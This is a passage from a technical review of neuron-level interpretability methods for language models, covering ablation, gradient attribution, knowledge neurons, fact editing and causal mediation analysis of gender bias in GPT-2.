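| Zero | 48.0% | 41.8% | 48.7% |
| Resampled | 17.9–27.0% | 26.0–29.9% | 16.1–24.8% |

Peak ablation did the least damage here, but only slightly less than mean and zero ablation, and it did worse than both when 90% of RoBERTa's neurons were ablated. Pochinkov and colleagues attribute the small differences to most of these neurons having values centred on zero, which often makes the three replacements nearly the same. The figures for resampling are low partly because they took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, which can differ more from the original text than another ordinary sentence would.

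All of these replacements treat every value of a neuron alike. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) proposes a method that, like NeuronLens, treats a value according to where it falls in the neuron's range. It strongly suppresses values specific to the target concept and more gently suppresses values shared with other concepts.

### Searching an LSTM one unit at a time

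The 2019 study of number agreement by Lakretz and colleagues is the most detailed use of single-unit ablation on an LSTM. They tested whether an existing language model, trained on Wikipedia with no special training in grammar, gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. They used sentences from natural text and seven sentence patterns filled with different words, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They then set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the tests.

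Two units in the second layer stood out. Unit 776 mattered only when the subject was plural, and unit 988 only when it was singular. The table lists every test on which removing one of them lowered accuracy by at least ten percentage points. A dash means a smaller drop.

| Example | Intact | Without 776 (plural) | Without 988 (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7% | – | 82.0% |
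| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| The boys near Pat greet | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| Sentences from natural text | 93.9% | 75.3% | – |

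On the other ten tests, which included simple sentences such as "the boy greets", the intact model was at least 99.2% accurate and removing either unit made little difference. The two units therefore matter mainly when other words separate the subject from the verb, and most of all when one of those words is a noun that differs from the subject in number.

These averages are global evidence about each sentence pattern. The drop in the second row means that at least 198 of the 600 sentences changed from right to wrong, but it doesn't show which ones.

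Lakretz and colleagues also examined how the units affect the choice of verb form. The singular unit stores a singular subject as a negative value, and its output weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so their product raises the scores of those forms. Similarly, the plural unit stores a plural subject as a negative value and has negative output weights to plural verb forms. When the subject is plural, the singular unit's input gate stays mostly shut and its cell is probably already near zero. This would explain why setting the unit to zero has little effect in those sentences.

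The simple sentences must depend on other units. The researchers found ten more units in the second layer with similar output weights, but these tracked only the most recent noun. Removing any one of them had little effect, but removing all ten lowered accuracy on the easy tests significantly more than removing random groups of ten. The two long-range units almost always held the correct number even when the model chose the wrong verb, so the short-range units may have outweighed them in some of these errors.

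The long-range units also need to keep the number until the verb arrives. To find units that track sentence structure, Lakretz and colleagues trained a regression to predict how many phrases are still open at each word, which explained 85% of the variance on test sentences. They selected the units with unusually large weights and removed them together. This hurt agreement across an intervening noun more than removing random groups of the same size, though the result for "the boys near the car greet" was borderline ($p=0.052$).

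One of these units, number 1150, had a clear pattern. Its activity stayed positive from the subject to the verb and dropped sharply afterwards, even when the sentence contained a relative clause with its own verb. Its connections to the two number units were also exceptionally strong. The table gives them in standard deviations from the average incoming connection:

| Connection from unit 1150 | To unit 776 | To unit 988 |
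|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Input gate | −16.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, these weights push the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, so the number units keep their contents when new nouns appear. When unit 1150 turns negative after the verb, the same weights have the opposite effect, and the number units can store the number of a new subject. The number units also inhibit each other, which makes it less likely that both signal a number at once.

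The evidence about unit 1150 is less direct than the evidence about the number units. It comes from the unit's activity, its weights and the effect of removing a whole group of units. Removing unit 1150 alone did not reduce accuracy to chance. However, the main findings recurred in models trained from other random starting weights. In 2026, Arora and colleagues found an agreement circuit in Llama 3.1 8B that contains many more units.

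### Removing units in order of importance

Instead of testing every unit, a researcher can rank the units first and then remove them in that order. Xin, Lin and Yu (2019), in *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?*, did this with an LSTM of 50 units that labels the names of people, places and organizations in text. A neuron here is an entry $h_i$ of the hidden state. Its contribution to label $j$ is $W_{i,j}h_i$, where $W_{i,j}$ is the output weight from the neuron to the label. Its sensitivity to the label is the difference between two averages:

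$$s_{i,j}=\mathbb E\big[W_{i,j}h_i\mid \text{prediction}=j\big]-\mathbb E\big[W_{i,j}h_i\mid \text{prediction}\neq j\big]$$

Suppose the weight is 2 and the neuron averages 0.6 on words that the model labels as the start of a place name and −0.1 on all other words. The sensitivity is then 1.2 − (−0.2) = 1.4. A neuron with a large but constant activation would have a sensitivity of 0.

Some neurons were sensitive to one label, some to several and some to none. Xin and colleagues calculated the rankings on one dataset and tested them on a second by setting neurons to zero one after another. When they followed the ranking for a label, accuracy on that label fell much faster than accuracy on the others. Overall accuracy hardly changed, probably because most words are not part of a name. Removing a neuron that ranked highly for two labels affected both.

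These results, measured over the whole test set, confirm that the ranking finds neurons the model uses. The sensitivity score covers only a neuron's direct contribution to the current label, but removing a neuron from an LSTM can also affect the labels of later words through the recurrent connections. Xin and colleagues trained three more models from different random initial weights. The neurons for a given label were not necessarily the same across models, but in all four, neurons sensitive to the first word of a type of name tended to be sensitive to later words in that type of name too.

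### When removing one neuron changes nothing

A neuron can contribute to a model's output even if removing it alone doesn't change that output. Suppose the output is $\max(a,b)$ and two neurons have the values $a=b=1$. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero reduces it to 0. Ablating one neuron at a time would therefore give both neurons a score of 0, even though together they account for the entire output.

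Adding up the effects of removing single neurons can also overestimate their combined effect. If the output is $\min(a,b)$, removing either neuron lowers it by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, but the single effects add up to 2.

Language models often seem to store the same information in several units. Radford and colleagues suggested that one LSTM unit held nearly all of their network's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *Interpretability and Feature Representations*, removed this unit from the features of a sentiment classifier and found that accuracy changed little and sometimes rose. A classifier using 100 random units from the same network could also do better than one using only the sentiment unit. These results show that other units also carry information about sentiment.

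Testing every combination of neurons would reveal all such cases, but $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied has 1,300 units, which form 844,350 pairs and about $10^{391}$ subsets. Researchers use several approximations instead:

- A sequential search removes one component after another and keeps only those whose removal raises the loss by more than a set amount. With $\max(a,b)$, it would discard whichever neuron it tested first and keep the other, so the result depends on the order.
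- Gradient methods estimate every single removal at once and keep the components with the largest estimates. They are fast, but they don't test combinations.
- Mask training multiplies each component's normal value by a coefficient $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and its replacement by $1-\alpha$. It then adjusts all the coefficients together, with a penalty for each component it keeps.

Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a second model to find the fewest input words whose removal changes a classification. The reward was 1 divided by the number of removed words if the label changed, and 0 otherwise. This avoids a full search but does not guarantee the smallest set.

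### Compensation in recent models

In $\max(a,b)$, the second neuron is already active when the first is removed. In a transformer, later components can also change their behaviour in response to an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads in GPT-2 small that help the model complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing them lowers the correct name's lead in logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

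To find such backups, Gong and colleagues measure the effect of removing a component twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set $\mathcal S$ of components that they already know to be important. They rank components by how much the size of this effect grows:

$$\text{growth}(u)=\text{effect}(u\mid \mathcal S\text{ removed})-\text{effect}(u\mid \mathcal S\text{ present})$$

In the $\max$ example with $\mathcal S=\{a\}$, neuron $b$ scores 1 − 0 = 1, while an irrelevant neuron scores 0 − 0 = 0. The method needs only two tests per component instead of one for every subset, but the analyst has to supply the first set. In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, while the best ranking based on the intact model alone did so 67% of the time.

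Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether compensating components really switch on after an ablation. They studied four large language models, including Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, that judged whether statements were true or false. In Llama, giving one MLP neuron in layer 18 the value it has on the opposite statement removed about 53% of the model's preference for the correct answer. The researchers then moved such neurons through intermediate values and measured how the contribution of later components changed:

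$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

At $\lambda=1$ the important neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has its value on the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. $E_r$ is the contribution of a later component $r$ to the correct answer. Ahmad and colleagues found that $E_r$ plotted against $\lambda$ was roughly a straight line, whereas the contribution of a component that switched on only after the signal disappeared would stay level at first and then rise. The slope $\gamma_r$ was reliably different from zero for 68 of 81 components, a mixture of neurons and other directions. It was negative for 52 of them, which means they counteract the important neuron even in the intact model.

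Suppose one neuron adds 4 to the correct answer's score and a later neuron always subtracts half of whatever the first adds, so the total is 2. Removing the first neuron also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 2. The later neuron seems to have made up for half of the loss, although it has followed the same rule throughout. The search for growing effects would miss the later neuron, because removing it changes the score by 2 in the intact model and by 0 once the first neuron is gone.

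In their interpretation, zero, mean and resampled replacements are different, uncontrolled values of $\lambda$, so the amount of apparent repair depends on the replacement as well as the model. Their evidence comes mainly from one true-or-false task, and they chose components linked to words like "true" and "false", so the share of counteracting components may be lower elsewhere.

Both kinds of compensation can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment on Pythia-410M, a smaller transformer, that removed ten attention heads one at a time. These heads retrieve information from earlier in the text. With each removal, the backup heads contributed more and other heads that normally suppress copied words did so less, until the suppression had almost disappeared by the tenth removal.

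## Attributing a single prediction to neurons

Ablating each of BERT base's 36,864 MLP neurons separately takes 36,864 runs of the model for a single prompt. Attribution methods instead estimate each neuron's effect from gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an activation changes slightly, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons.

The resulting scores are local, so researchers have to combine scores from several inputs to draw a conclusion about a fact or a task.

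### Why one gradient is not enough

Suppose a neuron with activation $a$ affects the output through this function:

$$f(a)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-a)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as the neuron's activation $a$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At $a = 2$, the gradient is 0 because small changes in $a$ don't affect the output. The neuron would therefore appear irrelevant in a ranking by gradient, although setting $a$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

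Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, solves this problem by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline value $a'$ and ends at the actual activation $a$. The score is the average gradient multiplied by the distance:

$$\text{IG}(a)=(a-a')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)}{\partial a}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the full rise in the output.

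In a real network, researchers approximate the integral with $m$ steps:

$$\text{IG}(a)\approx\frac{a-a'}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f\big(a'+\tfrac{k}{m}(a-a')\big)}{\partial a}$$

With 20 steps, nine points lie where the gradient is 1, ten lie where it is 0, and one falls on the corner. The estimate is 0.9 or 1.0, depending on which gradient the software uses at the corner. More steps make the estimate more accurate, but each step requires another backward pass.

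Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the idea to hidden neurons in 2018. Their measure, conductance, moves the network's input along the path and records how much of the input's attribution passes through each neuron. Later studies of language models moved the neuron's own activation instead.

If only one neuron's activation changes, the exact integral is $f(a)-f(a')$. With a baseline of zero, this equals the effect of zero ablation. The two can differ when several neurons change together. Suppose the output is $1-\text{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ and both neurons have an activation of 1. Setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so both score 0 under single ablation. If both move from 0 to 1 together, each has a gradient of 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each scores 0.5. Integrated gradients can therefore assign nonzero scores to redundant neurons that score 0 under single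 ablation.

### What the baseline changes

The score compares the neuron's activation with a baseline. In their agreement experiments, Arora and colleagues had matching sentences for some inputs, such as "The parent" for "The parents", and used the neuron's value on the matching sentence as the baseline. For a version of the test without matching sentences, they used zero.

Suppose two neurons each add twice their activation to the logit difference between "are" and "is":

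| Neuron | Value on "The parents" | Value on "The parent" | Score with zero baseline | Score with matching sentence as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |

Neuron B contributes more to the prediction, but its contribution is unrelated to the difference between singular and plural. A zero baseline would rank it first, whereas using the matching sentence as the baseline would rule it out. A matching sentence is therefore better for finding neurons that encode a particular distinction, but the analyst has to know the distinction in advance.

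### From several prompts to one fact

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used integrated gradients to look for MLP neurons that express facts in BERT base. They represented a fact by three parts, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin. BERT had to fill the blank in prompts like "The capital of Ireland is ___", and the researchers scored each neuron's contribution, at the blank, to the probability of the correct answer. The procedure has four steps:

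1. Express the fact in several differently worded prompts. The dataset had 34 relations, with 8.63 prompt templates each on average.
2. For each prompt, calculate every neuron's score with a baseline of zero and 20 steps.
3. For each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than 0.2 times the highest score.
4. Keep only the neurons that pass this threshold on a large enough share of the prompts. The required share starts at 70% and changes by five percentage points at a time until the average number of neurons is between two and five.

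If a fact has nine prompts, the method keeps a neuron that passes on eight of them and drops one that passes on five, even if that neuron has the highest score on all five. Dai and colleagues assume that neurons expressing the fact are active for every wording, whereas neurons for grammar or particular words vary with the prompt.

The final step uses local scores, each covering one prompt, to claim that the retained neurons express a fact however it is worded. The evidence is usually eight or nine prompts per fact. This may be why Sajjad and colleagues classify the method's scope differently from Calderon and Reichart.

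Dai and colleagues found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. They had adjusted the required share to get between two and five, so this average does not show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. The overlap between facts is more informative. On average, two facts shared 1.23 neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. When the researchers scored neurons by activation instead, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92, so gradients picked out neurons much more specific to a fact.

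Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on text from the web. Average activation was 0.485 on texts that mentioned both parts of a fact, with the answer masked, and 0.019 on texts that mentioned the first part, with random words masked. But the model had to predict different kinds of words in the two groups, so the neurons may have responded to the type of missing word. Individual examples that mask the same answer avoid this problem. The neurons for Ireland's capital had an average activation of 5.77 on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and 1.27 on "Dublin just might be the most iconic destination in all of Ireland". This suggests that the neurons respond to more than the two names occurring together, but Dai and colleagues published only a few such examples.

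### Suppressing, amplifying and editing

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, so a probability of 0.50, for example, would fall to about 0.35. Doubling the activations raised the probability by 31.17%. The same two changes to the neurons chosen by activation alone had almost no effect (−1.47% and −1.27%).

Suppressing these neurons has an effect partly because of how they were selected. With a baseline of zero, a neuron's attribution estimates how much the probability falls when the neuron is set to zero, so the method picks neurons for which this fall is large. The increase after doubling is stronger evidence, because the attribution is calculated only from activations between zero and the normal value.

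Dai and colleagues then tried to change the facts themselves. For each neuron $i$, the down-projection has a vector $v_i$ that the neuron's activation multiplies before the result enters the residual stream. To replace an answer $t$ with a new answer $t'$, they changed this vector:

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i-e_t+8\,e_{t'}$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_{t'}$ are the word embeddings of the two answers. To limit side effects, they excluded neurons shared by at least 10% of the facts with the same relation. On ten facts per relation, the edit changed the model's top answer in 48.5% of cases and made the new answer the top one in 34.4%. The same edit on random neurons changed 4.7% of answers and never produced the intended one. The location of the edit therefore matters, but about two thirds of the edits did not produce the intended answer.

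In another test, they tried to erase four whole relations by setting the output vectors of 20 neurons to zero. They measured the result by perplexity, which is higher when the model gives the correct answers lower probabilities:

| Erased relation | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Change on other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 1,450 | 2,996 | +1.1% |
| Country of citizenship | 28.0 | 38.3 | +4.2% |
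| Occupation | 2,279 | 5,202 | +4.3% |
| Work location | 58 | 140 | +10.1% |

The damage was mostly limited to the erased relation. But a perplexity of 1,450 means the correct answer typically had a probability of about 1 in 1,450, so BERT could barely predict places of birth or occupations even before the erasure. It did much better on citizenship, where erasure had the smallest effect. Dai and colleagues present both editing tests as a proof of concept and leave precise editing to future work.

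### Knowledge or token patterns

If these neurons store knowledge, the procedure should give different results for facts and for grammar. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies it to pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical feature, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The paper covers BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B, and gives the most detail on BERT's choice between "this", "that", "these" and "those".

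The procedure selected the same neuron for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun, and another neuron for at least three quarters of the combinations with "this" or "that". It never selected either neuron for the opposite number. When Niu and colleagues set the plural neuron to zero, plural words such as "both" and "several" became less likely and most singular words became more likely, although the search had not included these words. The singular neuron had a weaker effect.

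The procedure doesn't always find so few neurons. When BERT had to predict the noun instead of the word before it, the procedure found dozens for each number.

Niu and colleagues found that the neurons for grammar and the neurons for facts were in the same top layers and were similarly concentrated. They argue that neither kind holds knowledge.

The neurons may follow word frequencies rather than a grammatical rule. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. English allows "scattered rioting", so the word doesn't require a plural noun, but it usually occurs with one. A neuron that represented the grammatical rule would probably not affect the word's probability.

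The other is that changing the neurons rarely changes the model's choice. In the test with "this" and "these", accuracy fell from 100% to 94.8%, and in three similar tests it fell by 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation by Yao and colleagues, in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

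Niu and colleagues also tested ROME, a 2022 method that edits an MLP's weights instead of a few neurons. It changed the targeted answer in at least 96% of cases, but the change often did not carry over to related statements. After an edit made GPT-2 XL name Rome as Canada's capital, the model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns", which resemble linguistic or factual categories without matching them.

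Some evidence still supports knowledge neurons. Facts with different relations shared almost no neurons, and editing those neurons produced the intended answer about a third of the time, whereas editing random ones never did. Integrated gradients will return high-scoring neurons for any prediction, so finding grammar neurons with the same method doesn't show that the fact neurons are unrelated to facts. Niu and colleagues themselves describe the neurons as places where information is highly concentrated, while the rest of the model makes the final decision.

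A small effect could also be due to redundancy. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) cites work by Chen and colleagues on "degenerate" knowledge neurons, where different sets of neurons encode the same fact.

The dispute depends partly on what counts as knowledge. If knowing Canada's capital requires a model to reverse the statement and recognise synonyms, the evidence does not support the existence of knowledge neurons. It does support the narrower claim that a few neurons in BERT affect how likely it is to complete certain prompts correctly. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search for such neurons to models that process both images and text.

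### Neurons that write the answer and neurons that activate them

Integrated gradients takes a lot of compute in large models, because they have many more neurons and the method needs several backward passes per prompt. In *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Yu and Ananiadou (2023) proposed a score that needs no gradients. They studied GPT-2 large and Llama 7B, and included both MLP neurons and the corresponding units in attention heads.

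Suppose $x$ is the residual stream just before an MLP block adds its output, and a neuron adds the vector $mv$, its activation times its output vector. The score for the word $w$ is the increase in log probability:

$$\text{Imp}=\log p(w\mid x+mv)-\log p(w\mid x)$$

The researchers calculate each probability by converting the vector directly into word probabilities, skipping the remaining layers. The score therefore covers only what the neuron writes directly into the residual stream.

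A neuron's effect on a word's probability depends on how much it adds to the scores of competing words as well as to the word's own score. Suppose the model gives four words raw scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the first has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these scores raises that probability to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 has the same effect, although it adds twice as much to the first word's score.

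Using the logarithm gives more weight to early contributions. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 adds only 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log probability, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.1 to the probability and 0.18 to the log probability. In Llama, ranking neurons by the increase in probability selected only neurons from layer 23 upwards, whereas ranking them by the increase in log probability also selected neurons from as early as layer 17.

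Yu and Ananiadou tested their score on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. For each question, they set the ten highest-scoring MLP neurons to zero and measured the average probability of the correct answer. They compared this with seven other scores that require no gradients, some of which use the answer's rank among all the words that the neuron's output vector promotes:

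| Score used to choose the ten neurons | GPT-2 large | Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 7.1% | 21.5% |
| Increase in log probability | 3.4% | 9.2% |
| Log probability from the neuron alone | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Increase in probability | 3.7% | 10.0% |
| Activation size divided by rank | 4.0% | 13.0% |
| Rank alone | 5.8% | 18.1% |
| Length of the output vector | 7.1% | 21.3% |
| Activation size times length | 8.1% | 22.6% |
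| Activation size alone | 8.6% | 22.9% |

The proposed score did best, but the next two were close. Removing the most active neurons raised the probability of the correct answer, which fits Dai and colleagues' finding that high activation is a poor guide to importance. Yu and Ananiadou acknowledge that they did not compare their score with gradient methods or causal mediation, so the table doesn't show whether the score can replace integrated gradients.

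High-scoring neurons, which Yu and Ananiadou call value neurons, write information about the answer into the residual stream. Other neurons, called query neurons, matter because they activate the value neurons. Yu and Ananiadou find query neurons by taking the dot product of a neuron's output vector and the value neuron's input weights. A large product means the earlier neuron raises the value neuron's activation. This method ignores the nonlinearity, which Yu and Ananiadou argue usually doesn't change the neurons' ranking.

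The value neurons were in deep layers. The query neurons, which are the MLP neurons that activated the attention value neurons, were mostly in shallow and middle layers. Setting 1,000 query neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 95% in both models, compared with 1.1% for random neurons. A score that measures only direct contributions would miss many query neurons.

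Most of these findings apply only to individual sentences, because the researchers chose new neurons for each one. To measure recurrence, they counted the neurons that ranked in the top 300 on more than half of the sentences with a given type of answer. In Llama, an average of 14.1% of the 300 value neurons met this threshold, compared with 5.2% of the query neurons. For languages, capitals and countries, a single query neuron did. The neurons identified for one question about a capital are therefore poor predictors of those involved in another.

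### One backward pass with frozen nonlinearities

Another way to reduce the cost is to simplify the network for the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, run the model normally on one input and then treat parts of each nonlinear operation as constants when they calculate the gradients. Llama's nonlinearity, SiLU, shows how this works:

$$\text{SiLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{sigm}(x)$$

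The curve is lowest at about $x=-1.28$, where the output is −0.28 and the gradient is 0. RelP keeps $\text{sigm}(x)$ fixed at its current value of 0.22, which turns the curve into the straight line $0.22x$. Multiplying this line's gradient, 0.22, by the input, −1.28, gives the whole output of −0.28.

RelP treats the other operations similarly. It holds constant the number that normalization divides the vector by and, in attention, how much each token attends to the others. When the model multiplies two activations, RelP gives each half of the credit, because ordinary gradients would count the product twice.

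The score for a neuron is its change from the baseline multiplied by the gradient of this simplified network:

$$\text{RelP}(a)=(a-a')\,\frac{\partial F_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial a}$$

$F_{\text{frozen}}$ is the output measure, such as a logit difference, in the simplified network. Comparing two inputs takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The scores are local because the frozen values come from one input, so researchers average the scores over a dataset to get a result for the whole dataset.

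Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with the ordinary gradient multiplied by the same change in activation. They used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model had to work out who received an object, and checked both estimates against the effects of replacing the activations. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, the correlation with those effects was 0.006 for the ordinary gradient and 0.956 for RelP. The estimates summed all dimensions of a layer's output, so these correlations are not evidence about single neurons.

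Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for their version of integrated gradients, and was the scoring method that made neuron circuits perform as well as sparse autoencoders in their tests.

RelP doesn't solve every problem with gradients. In $1-\text{ReLU}(1-a)$ with $a=2$, the ReLU receives −1 and multiplies it by 0. RelP fixes this 0, which leaves the gradient at 0, so it scores the neuron at 0 while integrated gradients scores it at 1. RelP also fixes the attention weights, so a neuron gets no credit for changing which tokens a head attends to.

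### Neurons that help or hinder a task

The methods described so far mostly look for neurons that support the correct answer, although integrated gradients also produces negative scores. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses both neurons that support the correct answer and neurons that work against it. Its method, NeuronLLM, looks for MLP neurons that affect a whole multiple-choice task, such as classifying the sentiment of a sentence.

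A model can choose the right option by luck or because it prefers a certain letter, so the researchers create three versions of each question with the four answers in different orders. A neuron that favours the letter B whatever the question helps when B is correct and hurts when it isn't. Adding up the neuron's scores over the three versions reduces its influence.

They calculate integrated gradients in 16 steps from a baseline of zero. The output is the probability of the correct letter relative to the other three, so a neuron that raises the probability of all four letters equally scores 0. They do this for five questions per task and discard neurons that rank among the most helpful on one question and the most harmful on another. Of the rest, they keep the 100 with the highest total scores as "good" neurons and the 100 with the lowest as "bad" ones.

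To make the model worse at a task, they set good neurons to zero and double the activations of bad ones. To make it better, they do the opposite. They always change 100 neurons in total and test them on 100 new questions, each in three versions. The table shows the average relative change in accuracy over four tasks:

| Model | Attempt to lower accuracy | Attempt to raise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
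| Llama 2 7B | −51.4% | +16.7% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −54.2% | +22.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | −33.0% | +9.2% |

In Llama 2 7B, changing only good neurons lowered accuracy by 42.1%, and changing only bad ones lowered it by 44.6%. An adapted version of Dai and colleagues' method lowered it by 12.8%.

These comparisons favour NeuronLLM somewhat. The researchers tried different proportions of good and bad neurons, from all good to all bad, and reported the best result. The combined figure therefore can't be lower than the figure for either kind alone, and methods that find only good neurons had fewer chances to do well. In a fairer comparison, a rival scoring method called TN used both good and bad neurons in the same way. TN then lowered accuracy by 39.7% in Llama 2 7B, still less than NeuronLLM's 51.4%.

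The test questions provide evidence about each task as a whole, although the neurons came from only five questions. The labels "good" and "bad" apply only within a task, since Li and colleagues also found neurons that helped with one task and hindered another.

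## Measuring causal effects by swapping activations

An attribution score estimates how the output would change if a neuron had a different value. Researchers can also measure this change directly by running the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copying a neuron's activation from one run into the other, and letting the model finish. If the prompts differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, the result shows how much of the model's response to that difference passes through the neuron.

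### Total, direct and indirect effects

The method comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of a change into a part that passes through an intermediate variable and a part that does not. For example, a drug may give patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug's effect through the aspirin is indirect, and the rest of its effect is direct. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this to language models, with a change to the prompt in place of the drug and a neuron in place of the aspirin.

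One of their prompts is "The nurse said that", which a model can continue with "he" or "she". They measure gender bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

$$y(u)=\frac{p(\text{he}\mid u)}{p(\text{she}\mid u)}$$

In the changed prompt $u'$, "man" replaces "nurse". In the example, this raises the ratio from 3.1% / 22.4% = 0.14 to 31.5% / 2.4% = 13.1.

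Let $z(u)$ be a neuron's value on the original prompt and $z(u')$ its value on the changed one. The expression $y(u;z(u'))$ is the ratio when the model reads the original prompt but the neuron has its value from the changed one. The three effects are relative changes in the ratio:

$$\text{Total}=\frac{y(u')}{y(u)}-1,\qquad \text{Indirect}=\frac{y(u;z(u'))}{y(u)}-1,\qquad \text{Direct}=\frac{y(u';z(u))}{y(u)}-1$$

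Suppose the four possible runs give these ratios:

| Prompt | Neuron's value taken from | Ratio | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original prompt | 0.2 | – |
| Changed | Changed prompt | 2.0 | Total: 2.0 / 0.2 − 1 = 9 |
| Original | Changed prompt | 0.3 | Indirect: 0.3 / 0.2 − 1 = 0.5 |
| Changed | Original prompt | 1.8 | Direct: 1.8 / 0.2 − 1 = 8 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 8.5 instead of 9, because the neuron's value makes a different amount of difference on each prompt. Switching it to the changed value raises the ratio by 0.1 on the original prompt (from 0.2 to 0.3) but by 0.2 on the changed prompt (from 1.8 to 2.0). The indirect effect includes only the first of these increases. If we used the second instead, the neuron's effect would be 0.2 / 0.2 = 1, and 8 + 1 = 9. The effects add up exactly when the two increases are equal:

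$$y(u')-y(u';z(u))=y(u;z(u'))-y(u)$$

Vig and colleagues found that this no-interaction condition held approximately for GPT-2's attention heads, even though the model is nonlinear.

Which prompt a neuron affects more also depends on the scale. In the example, the neuron multiplies the ratio by 1.5 on the original prompt and by 1.11 on the changed one. Its effect is therefore smaller on the changed prompt on a logarithmic scale, although the ratio itself increases by more.

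### Gender bias in GPT-2

For their neuron experiments, Vig and colleagues combined 17 templates, such as "The ___ said that", with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. They replaced professions stereotyped as female with "man" and those stereotyped as male with "woman". They defined a neuron as one dimension of a layer's output or of the word embedding, which they call layer 0, and swapped its value only at the profession word. They used two other datasets, Winobias and Winogender, only for attention heads.

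The table compares the total effect with the sum of the indirect effects of all neurons, each swapped separately:

| Version of GPT-2 | Parameters | Total effect | Sum of single-neuron effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distil | 82 million | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| Small | 117 million | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 345 million | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| Large | 774 million | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| XL | 1,558 million | 225.2 | 2.9 |

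A small GPT-2 with random weights had a total effect of only 0.12, so the bias comes from training. On these prompts, the largest model had by far the largest total effect, but the effect did not grow steadily with model size.

Swapping all neurons at once gives the total effect, which is much larger than the sum of the single effects. Vig and colleagues conclude that the neurons reinforce one another. But some of the gap would appear even if the neurons acted independently, because changes to the ratio multiply. Two neurons that each double the ratio have single effects of 1, which add up to 2. Together they quadruple the ratio, which is an effect of 3.

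To measure how concentrated the effect was, Vig and colleagues ranked the neurons in GPT-2 small by their individual effects and swapped more and more of them together. Swapping about 4% of the neurons was enough to match the total effect, and 57% of these were in the embedding or the first layer. Most of the remaining neurons contributed little, and many reduced the effect.

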